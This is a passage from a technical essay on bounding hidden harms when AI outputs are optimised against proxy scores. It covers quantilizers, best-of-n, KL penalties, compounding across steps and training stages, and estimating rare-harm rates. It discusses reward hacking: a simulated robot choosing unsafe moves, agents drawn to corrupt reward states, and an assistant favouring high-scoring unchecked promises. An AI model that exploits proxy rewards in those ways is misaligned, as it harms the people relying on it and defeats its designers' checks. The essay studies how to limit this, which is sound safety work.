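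Some firms instead express caution through a low percentile of outcomes, as with *value at risk* in finance. This can miss rare harms. At q = 0.1, the invoice assistant makes an unchecked promise in 1% of replies. A manager who judges it by the 5th-percentile outcome sees the same thorough, correct reply whether a bad promise costs €500 or €50,000. A percentile does have the advantage that it always exists, whereas an average may not if losses are heavy-tailed. But a manager who uses one should set it well below the probability of the harm.

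### Combining the cost bound with the measured peak

The calculation so far assumes that the proxy score matches true quality, apart from hidden harm. But true quality often peaks and then falls as optimisation increases, so the measured peak is an upper limit on optimisation even when the stakes are low. In the GSM8K tests by Yu and colleagues, accuracy fell at large n even though wrong answers harmed nobody and a bound on hidden harm would have allowed any number of drafts.

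With a fixed limit, the company should generate either C/k drafts or the number at which true quality peaks, whichever is smaller. In the earlier example of a fitted best-of-n curve, true quality peaked at 147 drafts. With k = 0.001 and C = 0.05, the limit allows only 50 drafts, so the company should generate 50. If k were 0.0001, the limit would allow 500, and the company should stop at 147.

If the company weighs benefit against harm instead, it should maximise the measured gain minus nk. The peak is where one more draft adds nothing, but the company should stop earlier, where one more draft adds less than k. Somebody using HedgeTune, the algorithm that Khalaf and colleagues propose for finding the peak, could make this change by setting the derivative equal to k instead of zero. For the same fitted curve, counting its peak gain as €1, the results are:

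| Base cost k | Best n | Share of the peak gain |
|---|---|---|
| €0 | 147 | 100% |
| €0.001 | 45 | 97% |
| €0.01 | 13 | 87% |
| €0.10 | 3 | 55% |

Because the peak is so flat, even a tiny base cost moves the best n a long way. A tenth of a cent per reply cuts the best n by more than two-thirds, while the company gives up only 3% of the gain. Even designers who think hidden harms are very unlikely should probably stop well short of the peak. They should also exclude from k any harm that the measured curve already includes, to avoid counting it twice.

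Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured harms in a robotics test in *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking*. A simulated robot arm had to carry out 60 household tasks, such as putting an apple on a plate, without breaking safety rules about grasping objects or touching nearby hands. At each step the model proposed up to 75 short sequences of movements. A second simulator predicted the result of each sequence, scored it with equal weight on safety and progress, and chose the one with the highest score. The researchers deliberately put errors into this second simulator. One kind misplaced objects by about 10 centimetres, and the others made the predicted arm respond too weakly or too strongly.

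With a perfect simulator, going from one candidate to 75 cut the share of attempts that broke a rule from 10.3% to 4.5%. With the faulty simulators, the share fell only to 9.1%, and some tasks became more dangerous. In one group of tasks near human hands, violations fell at first, then rose from 10% at 30 candidates to 18% at 75, while the share of tasks completed safely fell from 82% to 70%. This is weak evidence that safety in that group peaks and then declines, because 10% and 18% are five and nine attempts out of 50. Khattar and colleagues also chose to show groups where the effect was strong.

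Once the number of candidates exceeds the value where performance peaks, selecting less aggressively may not reduce performance. With 75 candidates, picking at random among the high scorers, using the exponential weights of soft best-of-n, improved both safety and performance at a moderate temperature. With the simulator that predicted too strong a response, safe completions rose from 47.8% to 52.2% and violations fell from 9.5% to 7.2%. Very soft selection lost most of the benefit of having 75 candidates. The best temperature differed between kinds of simulator error, and random selection helped much less when the simulator misplaced objects.

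Khattar and colleagues also separate two kinds of unsafe choice that call for different responses to higher stakes. Sometimes the simulator predicted a violation, but the movement was still chosen because it made so much progress. A designer can prevent this by giving safety more weight in the score. In other cases the simulator wrongly predicted no violation. Rejecting every movement that looks unsafe does not prevent these cases, which became more common as the number of candidates grew. Changing q, n or β is mainly useful for this second kind, because the score should already penalise harms that the designers can recognise.

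### Are worst-case bounds too cautious?

Critics can fairly object that harm almost never grows in proportion to n. When Khattar and colleagues rejected every movement that looked unsafe, the number of unsafe choices the simulator missed rose from 95 with five candidates to 161 with 75. Under the bound, the number could have risen fifteenfold, but it rose by a factor of 1.7. A designer who relied on the bound would have given up most of the benefit of extra candidates to guard against a fifteenfold increase.

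Theory supports the objection when errors are light-tailed. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) shows that if rewards under the reference distribution have tails no heavier than a normal distribution's, the average reward can rise only in proportion to the square root of KL. The same inequality applies to hidden costs:

$$E_{\pi}[\text{hidden cost}] \le k + \sigma\sqrt{2\,D_{KL}}$$

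Here σ is a measure of spread, equal to the standard deviation if the costs are normal. For best-of-n, KL grows only with the logarithm of n, so this bound rises very slowly.

For example, suppose each reply wastes some of the customer's time, and the cost of that time is roughly normally distributed with a mean of 5 cents and a standard deviation of 2 cents. If the company wants to keep the average cost to at most 10 cents, the bound nk allows two drafts and the light-tailed bound allows 60, and most of the possible gain from best-of-n comes from going from two drafts to 60.

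If both benefit and harm are light-tailed, it is doubtful that higher stakes call for a moderate setting. Aminian and colleagues note that the gain in true reward from best-of-n can't grow faster than the square root of KL either. If both grow at that rate, whichever is larger at ten drafts is still larger at a thousand, so the stakes determine whether to optimise at all but not how much.

Yu and colleagues also prove that, in a simplified linear model, their penalty on unfamiliar replies beats plain best-of-n by a margin that grows with the square root of the logarithm of n. As n grows, their method also gets closer, in relative terms, to choosing the truly best draft. If this held in practice, a company could keep adding drafts. However, the proof assumes strong conditions on the reward model and the network that measures unfamiliarity, and it concerns average reward.

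But rare, severe harms behave differently from wasted minutes. A €500 loss in one reply in a thousand technically satisfies the light-tailed inequality, because the loss has an upper limit, but the smallest σ that works is about €134. For best-of-ten, the light-tailed bound on expected hidden cost is then €226, while the nk bound is €5. The nk bound, supposedly the cautious one, is therefore tighter by a factor of 45. A company also can't confirm from ordinary samples that its errors are light-tailed, which is why Kwa and colleagues searched for extreme scores directly.

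Harm may also be concentrated among the options an optimiser is most likely to choose. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* concedes that if corrupt states were scattered at random, choosing at random among good-looking states would achieve nothing. The case for choosing at random is that the agent prefers the corrupt states in the examples people worry about, such as the robot in the shower. Unchecked promises are similar because they score highest, and a fraudster would try to make sure they do.

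Designers don't have to choose one bound for everything. They can use the light-tailed bound for common, mild costs and the ratio bound for rare, severe ones, then add the two:

$$k_{mild} + \sigma\sqrt{2\,D_{KL}} + n\,k_{rare}$$

In the example of wasted time, the company could use 60 drafts. If one reply in a million might also lose the company €50, it could use 45 drafts and keep the total below 10 cents. If that loss were €500, it could use 19.

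## Sharing one risk limit across many decisions

The bound k/q applies to a single choice, but an assistant may write ten emails about an invoice before anyone pays it. Even if the assistant optimises only mildly in each email, the exchange as a whole can be far outside ordinary behaviour.

### Ten mild choices

Suppose each of the ten emails answers a small request from the supplier, and the clerks agree to half of such requests, more or less at random. Agreeing to nine or fewer does no harm, but agreeing to all ten commits the company to paying €512 it doesn't owe. They agree to all ten once in 1,024 exchanges, so the base cost is 50 cents per exchange.

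Now suppose the assistant quantilizes each email with q = 0.5, and agreeing always scores higher than refusing. It agrees every time and loses €512 in every exchange. No single email looks odd, since the clerks would have written the same one half the time. But the probability ratios multiply along the sequence:

$$\frac{\pi(a_1,\dots,a_m)}{\pi_{ref}(a_1,\dots,a_m)} \le \left(\frac{1}{q}\right)^m$$

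With ten choices at q = 0.5, a particular sequence can become 1,024 times as likely.

KL divergence adds up instead, so the divergence of the whole sequence is the sum of the average divergences at each step. Each email here contributes 0.69 nats (ln 2), so ten emails come to 6.9 nats (ln 1,024). A total in nats can make a long exchange look safer than it is, because going from five emails to ten doubles the KL divergence but multiplies the possible harm by 32.

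The same thing happens inside a single reply if a system adjusts each token choice. *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (2026) bounds the total KL of two such methods by TB/β, where T is the maximum length of the reply, B is the highest value the method can assign to a token, and β sets the strength of optimisation. Doubling the maximum length therefore doubles the bound.

### Costs that add and costs that combine

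Often the harm from one choice has nothing to do with the others. If the assistant answers ten unrelated suppliers, the total hidden cost is the sum of ten separate costs, and so

$$E[C_1 + \dots + C_m] \le \frac{k_1 + \dots + k_m}{q}$$

At 50 cents per reply, the total base cost is €5, and q = 0.5 limits the total expected hidden cost to €10. The multiplier is 2 for any number of suppliers.

Taylor gives an example of how assuming separate costs can go wrong in repeated games, the weakness MIRI mentions. A trading program buys or sells one share every minute, and its reference distribution is a coin flip. Another computer records a 0 for each purchase and a 1 for each sale, and after a million trades it runs the resulting file as a program. By choosing when to buy and sell, the trading program could write a hostile AI into that file. Each trade would be only twice as likely as under the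 coin flip, so someone who assumed that costs add would conclude that the trading program is at most twice as harmful as random trading.

Ranking each trade by profit doesn't favor writing that program, and Taylor suspected that quantilizing choices separately is usually safe. But the bound can't establish this, because its proof assumes the harms are separate.

Taylor asked whether a weaker assumption might be enough. One simple candidate is that the hidden cost is a sum of harms, each depending on at most r choices. If the choices are otherwise unrelated, any combination of r of them becomes at most (1/q)ʳ times as likely, so the total expected cost is at most the total base cost divided by qʳ. For harms that need two emails, q = 0.5 gives a multiplier of at most 4, however many emails the assistant writes. The designer would still have to rule out harms that depend on longer combinations,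 such as the million trades.

### Ranking whole plans or choosing at every step

A system can avoid compounding by writing out complete plans, ranking them once and sampling from the top fraction q. The maximum ratio for a whole plan is then 1/q. Taylor's optimality theorem also applies to plans, so no stepwise method has a higher average score under the same cap on that ratio.

For example, suppose a plan consists of ten choices, and the payoff of each is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 under the reference distribution.

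| Method | Joint cap on M | Average total |
|---|---|---|
| Reference distribution | 1 | 5.00 |
| Whole plans, q = 0.5 | 2 | 5.73 |
| Every choice, q = 0.5 | 1,024 | 7.50 |
| Whole plans, q = 1/1,024 | 1,024 | 7.94 |

Ranking whole plans could also match the stepwise average of 7.50 with a cap of only about 160.

The drawback of selecting whole plans is the amount of computing it takes. To sample from the top 1/1,024 of plans, the system has to write at least 1,024 of them, or more than 10,000 steps, while choosing at every step from batches of ten takes only 100. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* finds that when scores add up across a sequence, the number of whole sequences needed for a meaningful gain grows exponentially with their length, because nearly all long sequences score close to the average. Selecting one symbol at a time avoids this exponential growth.

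Beirami and colleagues explain that stepwise best-of-n is efficient because it in effect scores exponentially many complete sequences. This also makes it risky. *Controlled Decoding from Language Models* (2023) bounds the method's KL divergence by the number of blocks times the figure for a single choice, ln n − (n − 1)/n.

*Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models* (2025) reports such bounds for blocks of 16 tokens. As the number of candidates per block increased from two to 16, the bound rose from 2.9 to 27.7 nats, and the reward on the worst-served objective rose from 0.68 to 1.27. These bounds imply about 15 blocks per reply, over which the cap on M rises from about 33,000 to about 10¹⁸. Choosing the best of 16 whole replies would keep M at 16 and the KL below 1.9 nats.

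### Limiting the time spent in each situation

The assistant can't fully plan an email exchange in advance, because it doesn't know how the supplier will answer. Vanessa Kosoy's *quantilal control* covers this case. It assumes a finite Markov decision process, which has a finite set of situations, called states, a finite set of actions, and known probabilities of moving from one state to another. Each state has a known reward and an unknown penalty of zero or more, and later states may count for less. The designer knows only that the average penalty under a reference policy is at most k.

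A policy is quantilal if it has the best guaranteed performance under these conditions. Kosoy proved that the guarantee for any policy π is

$$E_{\pi}[\text{reward}] - k \max_s \frac{d_\pi(s)}{d_{ref}(s)}$$

where d(s) is the share of time spent in state s, with later times discounted. The worst case puts the whole penalty on the state whose share has risen most. If clerks spend 0.1% of their time in disputes over payment and the assistant spends 1%, the ratio for that state is 10, regardless of how many emails led there.

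The penalty depends only on the current state, so the ratio no longer has to compound, but the definition of a state becomes very important. If the states in the ten-email exchange include the number of requests granted so far, "all ten granted" is a state, and its share rises 1,024-fold. If they include only the current request and its answer, no state's share more than doubles, and the formula does not account for the harm.

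A quantilal policy never needs to depend on more than the current state and the time, and under ordinary exponential discounting it needs only the state. It may have to choose at random, whereas an ordinary optimal policy can always pick a single action. If the reference policy also depends only on the state, the best guarantee approaches a limit as discounting becomes weaker, so the theory still applies to systems that discount the future very little. *Computing an exact quantilal policy* (Kosoy, 2018) improves on the earlier approximate algorithm with one that finds an exact policy in polynomial time. Both algorithms need a full list of states and transition probabilities, which nobody has for email exchanges.

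### When many plans share one error

A system without a trusted reference policy needs another way to spread its risk. The quantilising agent in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* picks a high-reward state at random and stays there. Most agents have to keep moving, so a natural extension is to pick at random among high-reward policies. This can fail badly. For example, choosing at random among a hundred routes gives a robot no protection if they all lead to the shower where its reward sensor breaks.

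Everitt and colleagues therefore spread the choice over places that supply reward. They pair each policy with a set of states that each supply a minimum part of its reward, and they don't let the sets overlap. The agent picks a state at random from all the sets and follows the policy paired with it. If every policy earns at least δ from its set, the sets contain N states, and c states are corrupt, average regret is at most

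$$1 - \delta\left(1 - \frac{c}{N}\right)$$

With δ = 0.5 and one corrupt state among a hundred, the bound is about 0.51, on a scale where 1 is the worst. The bound weakens when the agent spends most of its time travelling between rewarding places, because this pushes δ towards zero. The agent must also evaluate every possible policy first, so Everitt and colleagues offer the method only as theory.

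They tested the simpler agent on a small grid. One corrupt tile showed a reward of 1 but had a true reward of 0, one to four goal tiles gave 0.9, and empty tiles gave 0.1. The table gives the average true reward over 100 runs for Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning method, and for quantilising agents with three different thresholds. The last column gives the expected reward from picking at random among the goal tiles and the corrupt tile.

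| Goal tiles | Q-learning | Threshold 0.2 | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.8 | Random pick |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.38 | 0.13 | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 0.03 | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 0.01 | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.72 |

Quantilising did better than Q-learning in every case. With two or four goal tiles, the results are close to those of the random pick, as expected. With one goal tile, two of the results are far lower. All three thresholds admit the same tiles, so the agent's definition doesn't explain the difference.

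Results also varied widely between runs, because each agent draws a tile once and then stays there. With four goal tiles, about one agent in five should settle on the corrupt tile permanently. Using a single draw for a long plan avoids compounding the risk, but makes the outcome of the whole plan depend on that draw.

### Dividing a joint limit

If harms can combine, the designer can set one cap on the joint ratio and divide it among the choices. The cap is still C/k, but k is now the base cost of the whole exchange. With a limit of €5 and a base cost of 5 cents, the joint cap is 100.

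Suppose there are two choices, with benefits that rise evenly with rank up to €1 for the first and €4 for the second. Quantilizing them with q₁ and q₂ gives up q₁/2 and 4q₂/2 of those benefits on average. The joint cap requires

$$\frac{1}{q_1 q_2} \le 100$$

so the product of q₁ and q₂ must be at least 0.01. When two numbers have a fixed product, their sum is smallest if they are equal. The two losses should therefore be the same, which means q₁ = 4q₂, and the solution is q₁ = 0.2 and q₂ = 0.05.

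| Division of the cap | q₁ | q₂ | Average total benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion to benefit | 0.2 | 0.05 | €4.80 |
| Equal | 0.1 | 0.1 | €4.75 |
| All on the second choice | 1 | 0.01 | €4.48 |

The choice with four times the benefit gets a quantile fraction a quarter as large, although dividing the joint cap equally loses only 5 cents. For best-of-n under the same cap, the optimal budgets are four drafts for the first choice and 25 for the second. A third choice worth less than 20 cents should get no optimisation, because any share of the cap would add more value to the other two.

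This calculation assumes that all the harm might depend on one particular combination of choices. If the harms simply add up, the designer can limit the total cost directly, and the best q for each choice is proportional to √(kᵢ/Bᵢ), where kᵢ is the choice's base cost and Bᵢ is its benefit. For example, if each of the two choices has a base cost of 1 cent and the total limit is 20 cents, the best settings are q₁ = 0.15 and q₂ = 0.075. The choice with the larger benefit now gets a q half as large as the other's, instead of a quarter as large.

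A joint cap becomes very restrictive as the number of choices grows. A cap of 100 allows q = 0.63 for each of ten equally valuable choices and about 0.95 for each of a hundred, which is close to imitation. A company that answers thousands of messages a day can't reasonably treat them all as one plan. It could apply a joint cap to the emails about one contract, where small concessions might combine, and add up expected costs across separate contracts.

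### Training in stages

Ratios can also compound during training. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) describes how the KL term can come to dominate the training loss, so that the policy almost stops improving. The paper's remedy, a *reference reset*, periodically replaces the reference policy with a recent copy of the policy in training, so the penalty starts again from zero.

Ackermann and colleagues tested resets on summaries of Reddit posts, using a gold reward model to compare the models' summaries with human-written ones. Resets raised the win rate of a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model from 62% to 78%, higher than a model almost three times its size achieved without them. Two other models gained 8 and 16 points, and a fourth stayed at about 82%. Results were weaker on AlpacaFarm, a set of general instructions, where resets did slightly better than an ordinary KL penalty for the smallest of three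 models (17.4% against 16.9%) and worse for the largest (49.2% against 52.8%).

In theory, resets only weaken the penalty. If each stage reaches its optimum, it multiplies the previous policy by exp(r/β), so after m stages

$$\pi_m(a) \propto \pi_{ref}(a)\, e^{m\,r(a)/\beta}$$

This is the optimum of a single stage with a KL coefficient of β/m. When Ackermann and colleagues matched the two arrangements in this way, proxy rewards were similar, as expected, but the gold reward was clearly higher with resets. Gradually lowering β while keeping the original reference helped less. They think resets help because a long stage lets training settle in a flat region of the reward, where the reward model is more accurate, and the next stage starts from there.

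This is good evidence that the route affects average quality, but it is no reason to expect fewer rare harms, because the optimum is the same. For the invoice assistant, four stages with β at €1 would give the following.

| Stage | Unchecked promises | KL from previous stage | KL from original | Expected hidden cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.63% | 0.08 | 0.08 | €3.14 |
| 2 | 3.2% | 0.14 | 0.47 | €16.19 |
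| 3 | 12.3% | 0.18 | 1.36 | €61.28 |
| 4 | 32.1% | 0.19 | 2.67 | €160.51 |

Each stage moves the policy at most 0.19 nats from the previous stage, but the final policy is 2.67 nats from the original, more than four times the sum of the separate moves. KL can grow much faster across stages of training than across the steps of one sequence, where it adds. For small changes, KL behaves like a squared distance, so four equal moves in the same direction produce about 16 times the KL of one.

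Quantilizers and best-of-n compound in the same way. If a company trains a model to imitate its own best-of-four replies, then samples the best of four from the new model, the result is equivalent to best-of-16 from the original. Five rounds would be equivalent to best-of-1,024, even though each round samples only four replies at a time.

A developer who wants a limit on the total change should keep a copy of the original model and measure every later policy against it. With resets, the developer can also multiply β by the planned number of stages. Four stages at β = €4 have the same optimum as one stage at €1, where the assistant makes an unchecked promise in 0.63% of replies instead of 32.1%.

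## Estimating stakes and adjusting the setting for each decision

How well a limit on the maximum probability ratio M protects a company depends on how accurately the company knows its base cost, k. To choose a setting, the company also needs to know the value of a better reply, B, and how far it can trust the proxy score.

B is the easiest to estimate because every reply gives some evidence about it. Staff could read a few hundred pairs of replies and estimate what the better one in each pair would be worth. Under the square-root rules, an error of a factor of two in B changes q by only a factor of 1.4, which costs less than a cent per reply at routine stakes.

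The company has to check the score on the drafts that optimisation would pick. Best-of-50 takes its reply from the top 2% of drafts 64% of the time, but a random audit of 1,000 drafts contains only about 20 of them, so the audit should include extra drafts with high scores. *Whether or Where?* (2026) works from the average true value at each score rank, and separates the questions of whether the true value of best-of-n starts to fall, where, and how fast.

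### How many harmless drafts are enough?

The expected harm from the reference distribution is much harder to estimate. Suppose the company wants at most one reply in a thousand to do harm, and plans to send the best of 50 drafts. Best-of-n can make harm up to n times as likely, so harmful drafts must make up no more than 0.001/50, or 2 in 100,000, of the reference distribution. If an audit of m random drafts finds no harm, the 95% upper bound on the harm rate is about ln(20)/m, or roughly 3/m. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) applies the same formula to software. Lowering the bound to 2 in 100,000 takes about 150,000 drafts with no harm found.

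| Harmless drafts in the audit | Upper bound on the base rate | Largest n within the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 |
| 15,000 | 1 in 5,000 | 5 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 10 |
| 150,000 | 1 in 50,000 | 50 |

A single harmful draft among the 150,000 would raise the upper bound to about 4.7/m, and the company could then use only 31 drafts.

Few companies can pay people to read 150,000 drafts. A company can instead run best-of-50 on 3,000 messages and have people read only the winners. This generates just as many drafts but takes a fiftieth of the reading. The result applies only to the reward model that picked the winners, whereas an audit of the reference distribution covers any way of choosing among 50 drafts.

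The company can also rule out harm in most cases by other means. If only 2% of messages are invoices, and the software cannot pay anybody in reply to the rest, the audit needs to cover only invoices. The tolerable harm rate among invoices is 50 times higher, so 3,000 drafts would be enough.

*Importance sampling* makes rare harms easier to find. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) alter a model's internal activations to make it less safe, sample from the altered model, and correct for the difference. Suppose an altered invoice assistant makes unchecked promises in 20% of drafts instead of 0.1%. Each promise then counts as 0.1/20, or 0.005, of a promise. About 100 promises in 500 altered drafts would give an estimate of one in a thousand, while 500 drafts from the original model would probably contain none. Angell and colleagues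 needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than brute-force sampling. But the method counts only harms that its judge detects, and if the altered model seldom writes a particular harm, most estimates will be too low.

Their results also suggest that a single value of k is not enough. Harmless-looking changes in the wording of a question shifted the harm rate by several orders of magnitude. When Llama-3.1-8B answered each of 313 dangerous questions once, it gave harmful answers to 1.6% of them. When it answered each question 10,000 times, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them.

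Forecasting from a small test is possible but imprecise. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimated how likely each test question was to produce dangerous information, then extrapolated from the ten worst questions. Their forecasts for the worst question in a much larger set were within a factor of ten 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. An error of that size in k would make q wrong by a factor of seven. The method also assumes that the test questions come from the same distribution as the real ones.

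*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies a stricter standard: how much a clean result should change somebody's mind. It would take about 230,000 harmless drafts to shift the odds tenfold away from a harm rate of 2 in 100,000 and toward half that rate. Kaur recommends tests that sharply separate safe models from unsafe ones. If an attack works on 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones, one failed attack provides as much evidence as about 4,400 clean prompts at a harm rate of one in a thousand. This is good advice for finding out whether a model can do harm, but choosing n also requires knowing how often it does so in ordinary use.

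Harms that take several steps need a different calculation. Suppose a fraudster has to get the assistant to accept a new contact, change the bank details, raise a limit and approve a payment. Testers try each step ten times from a prepared starting point and fail every time. In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) calculate from such results, with 97.5% confidence, that the chance of completing all four steps is at most 1% over 169 attempts if every refusal sends the fraudster back to the start. If the fraudster keeps each completed step, the 1% bound holds for only 10 attempts. Both figures assume that no earlier exchange makes a step easier than it was in testing, which could easily be false if the fraudster has found one good trick.

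### What a wrong estimate costs

With B = €1, the worst-case rule sets q to 0.1 when k is half a cent and to 1, which means imitation, when k is 50 cents. A company that mistakes one case for the other will set q too high or too low by a factor of ten.

| True base cost | Guarantee with q = 0.1 | Guarantee from imitation | Loss from the wrong choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| €0.005 | €0.90 | €0.495 | €0.405 |
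| €0.50 | −€4.05 | €0 | €4.05 |

In both rows the wrong q is off by a factor of ten, but the loss is ten times larger when the stakes are high. In general, a given relative error in q causes a loss proportional to the square root of the true k.

Usually the company is unsure which row it is in. The guarantee is linear in k, so for any q its expected value is

$$B\left(1 - \frac{q}{2}\right) - \frac{E[k]}{q}$$

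Only the mean of k matters, and a small chance of high stakes can dominate the mean.

| Chance that k is €0.50 rather than €0.005 | Mean k | Best q | Its guarantee | Guarantee with q = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | €0.005 | 0.10 | €0.90 | €0.90 |
| 1% | €0.010 | 0.14 | €0.86 | €0.85 |
| 5% | €0.030 | 0.24 | €0.76 | €0.65 |
| 10% | €0.055 | 0.33 | €0.67 | €0.41 |
| 50% | €0.25 | 0.71 | €0.29 | −€1.58 |

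At a 5% chance of high stakes, the company should more than double q, even though k is probably half a cent. A vague estimate of k also raises the best q. Suppose the estimate is log-normal, with a median of half a cent and a standard deviation of a factor of ten. The mean is then about 7 cents and the best q is 0.38.

Even a clean audit leaves the mean above zero. If every harm rate seemed equally likely beforehand, the mean rate after m harmless drafts is 1/(m + 2). With a €500 loss, a thousand harmless invoice drafts would leave a mean base cost of about 50 cents, and the company should still imitate its clerks. This starting assumption is very pessimistic for careful clerks, so outside evidence such as fraud statistics could reasonably lower the figure.

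Averaging is appropriate only if the company can survive the worst case and nobody has set a fixed limit. A regulator who wants 95% confidence would use the upper bound of 3/m, which allows about a third as many drafts as the mean.

The company would do better still if it could tell high-stakes messages from routine ones. With 5% of messages at high stakes, it could imitate on those and use q = 0.1 on the rest, for an average guarantee of about 86 cents instead of 76. Even if it missed one high-stakes message in ten, the best q for the messages it classified as routine would rise only from 0.10 to 0.12.

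### Methods that adjust case by case

No published experiment seems to have varied q, n or β with the stakes of each decision and measured the result. Several methods adjust the strength of optimisation, but mostly in response to something other than stakes.

One proposal sets q from the reliability of the score. If the score's average absolute error on ordinary actions is at most ε, a quantilizer's average error is at most ε/q, for the same reason that its hidden cost is at most k/q. If benefits rise evenly with rank, the best q is √(2ε/B), or 0.2 for an error of 2 cents. The full version estimates a probability distribution for the true value of each action and uses a *generalisation bound*, a statistical limit on the estimate's error on new data of the same kind. It then considers all true values consistent with the bound and chooses the policy with the best worst case. In toy examples,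 this sometimes excludes the highest-scoring actions because their estimates are too noisy. The proposal responds to stakes only if the designers measure errors in euros and their data include the expensive mistakes. For example, an average error of 2 cents would be badly misleading if the sample contained no unchecked promises.

Other methods estimate uncertainty separately for each reply. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, treat the reward as a random variable and replace it with its *entropic risk*:

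$$\tilde r = -\beta \ln E\left[e^{-r/\beta}\right]$$

For a normally distributed reward, the adjusted score is the mean minus variance/(2β). Suppose β is €1, a thorough reply has a mean reward of €2 with a standard deviation of €0.10, and an unchecked promise has a mean of €3 with a standard deviation of €1.50. The adjusted scores are about €2.00 and €1.88, so the thorough reply ranks higher.

The paper is theoretical, and good estimates of the variance are hard to get. With five reward models, the estimate is typically off by about 71%. *RewardUQ* (2026) describes an approach that needs less compute, which trains several small scoring networks on top of one language model. However, models that learned from the same clerks may all score unchecked promises highly, and then the variance is small where the error is large. Ono and colleagues found that penalising the variance among three reward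 models gave a win rate of about 6% on Reddit summaries, compared with 60% for their own method, and that larger reward models did not help.

The survey *From Passive Metric to Active Signal* (2026) recommends raising the KL penalty when the reward model's uncertainty is high and lowering it when that uncertainty is low. *Ignore the KL Penalty!* (2025) adapts the penalty to encourage exploration rather than caution, weakening it on tokens where the language model's own predictions are uncertain.

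The size of the reward can also set the penalty. Kang, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *GuirlVG*, trained a model to find the right place to click on a screen and multiplied β by each answer's reward as a share of the maximum. They reasoned that high-reward answers are the most likely to cause overoptimisation. Accuracy rose from 85.6% to 87.4%, but fell to 77.5% when they made the base β a hundred times smaller. This rule would give the invoice assistant's promises the full penalty because they score highest, but would give a harmful reply with a modest score a smaller one.

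Two more methods respond to the progress of training. *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* (Lee, Han and colleagues, 2025) sets β for each pair of replies by checking whether a slightly different β would separate the preferred reply from the rejected one more clearly. *SAFE* (Maity, 2026) adjusts a KL threshold according to how fast the reward is improving and how random the policy's output is. Either method could choose the same setting for a €5 mistake as for a €500 mistake.

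*Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) describes Risk-sensitive Alignment via Dominance (RAD), which lets designers choose how much the worst outcomes count. RAD uses a separately trained cost model to compare the new policy's whole distribution of costs with the reference model's. A medical service could put most of the weight on the replies with the highest costs, while a general assistant could weight all replies equally. The reference model gave safe replies 55% of the time, and an existing method that limits only average cost did so 93% of the time. RAD ranged from 88% to 97%, depending on the weighting.

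With all the weight on the replies with the highest costs, RAD reduced those costs compared with the existing method but slightly raised the average cost and made replies less helpful. A company facing rare disasters would want roughly this trade-off. But designers choose the weighting once per deployment, not once per decision, and RAD can limit only the costs that its cost model detects. The guarantee also requires that no part of the cost distribution gets worse, and the training constraint does not enforce this.

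The nearest thing to a β set by stakes comes from ordinary fine-tuning on examples. Goel, Maji and Mazumder (2026), in *Learning to Stay Safe*, predict how harmful each batch of training examples is, on a scale s from 0 to 1, and set

$$\beta = \beta_{min} + (\beta_{max} - \beta_{min})\,s$$

After fine-tuning on harmful examples, five models complied with harmful requests about 97% of the time. With the adaptive penalty, they complied 2% to 9% of the time, compared with 4% to 14% for an existing constrained method. This supports tightening the penalty where danger seems greater. However, the models were copying examples rather than pursuing a proxy score, and s measures how harmful a text looks, not how much damage it would do. The theoretical error bound also depends on the average error in s, which a rare but disastrous misjudgement would barely change.

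#### Choosing n for each message

Adaptive versions of best-of-n decide after each draft or batch whether to draw more. *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* (Jacobson, Xie and Frazier, 2026) describes a method that draws a second batch only if the expected improvement is worth the computing and the wait. The other adaptive methods the paper surveys weigh expected quality against computing or time, not against possible harm. InferenceTimePessimism and the HedgeTune algorithm of Khalaf and colleagues respond only to errors in the score.

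It would be easy to add harm. Expected hidden cost cannot exceed k times the average number of drafts, whatever the stopping rule, so the company can treat k as part of the price of each draft. Suppose computing is free and the best draft so far has rank u. One more draft would improve on it by B(1 − u)²/2 on average, so the assistant should stop once this falls below k, which happens at

$$u = 1 - \sqrt{\frac{2k}{B}}$$

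The assistant then sends the first draft in the top fraction √(2k/B) of the distribution. This rule is exactly a quantilizer with the best q from the square-root rule. On routine messages with B = €1, it would stop at the first draft in the top tenth, after ten drafts on average.

Without such a price, adapting n can increase the risk. Suppose a tenth of messages are invoices, with a k of 50 cents, and the rest have a k of half a cent. Generating ten drafts for every message would limit the expected hidden cost to about 55 cents per message. If the system rated invoices as harder and generated 55 drafts for each invoice and 5 for each other message, the average would still be ten, but the limit would rise to €2.77 per message.

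Stakes alone would not determine the best setting either, because in the robot tests by Khattar and colleagues, the best selection strength varied with the kind of simulator error.

Some models become more cautious when more money is involved. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) offered models gambles worth between $10 and $10 million. Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash would give up about 5% of a gamble's expected value to avoid the risk at the lowest stakes and about 15% at the highest. Two smaller open models stayed within 4% of risk-neutral at all stakes. The gambles had stated odds, so this caution would not protect a company from a harm the model overlooks. Because a model's caution can change with the stakes, tests on small payments may not predict how it handles large ones.

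### Decisions that look minor

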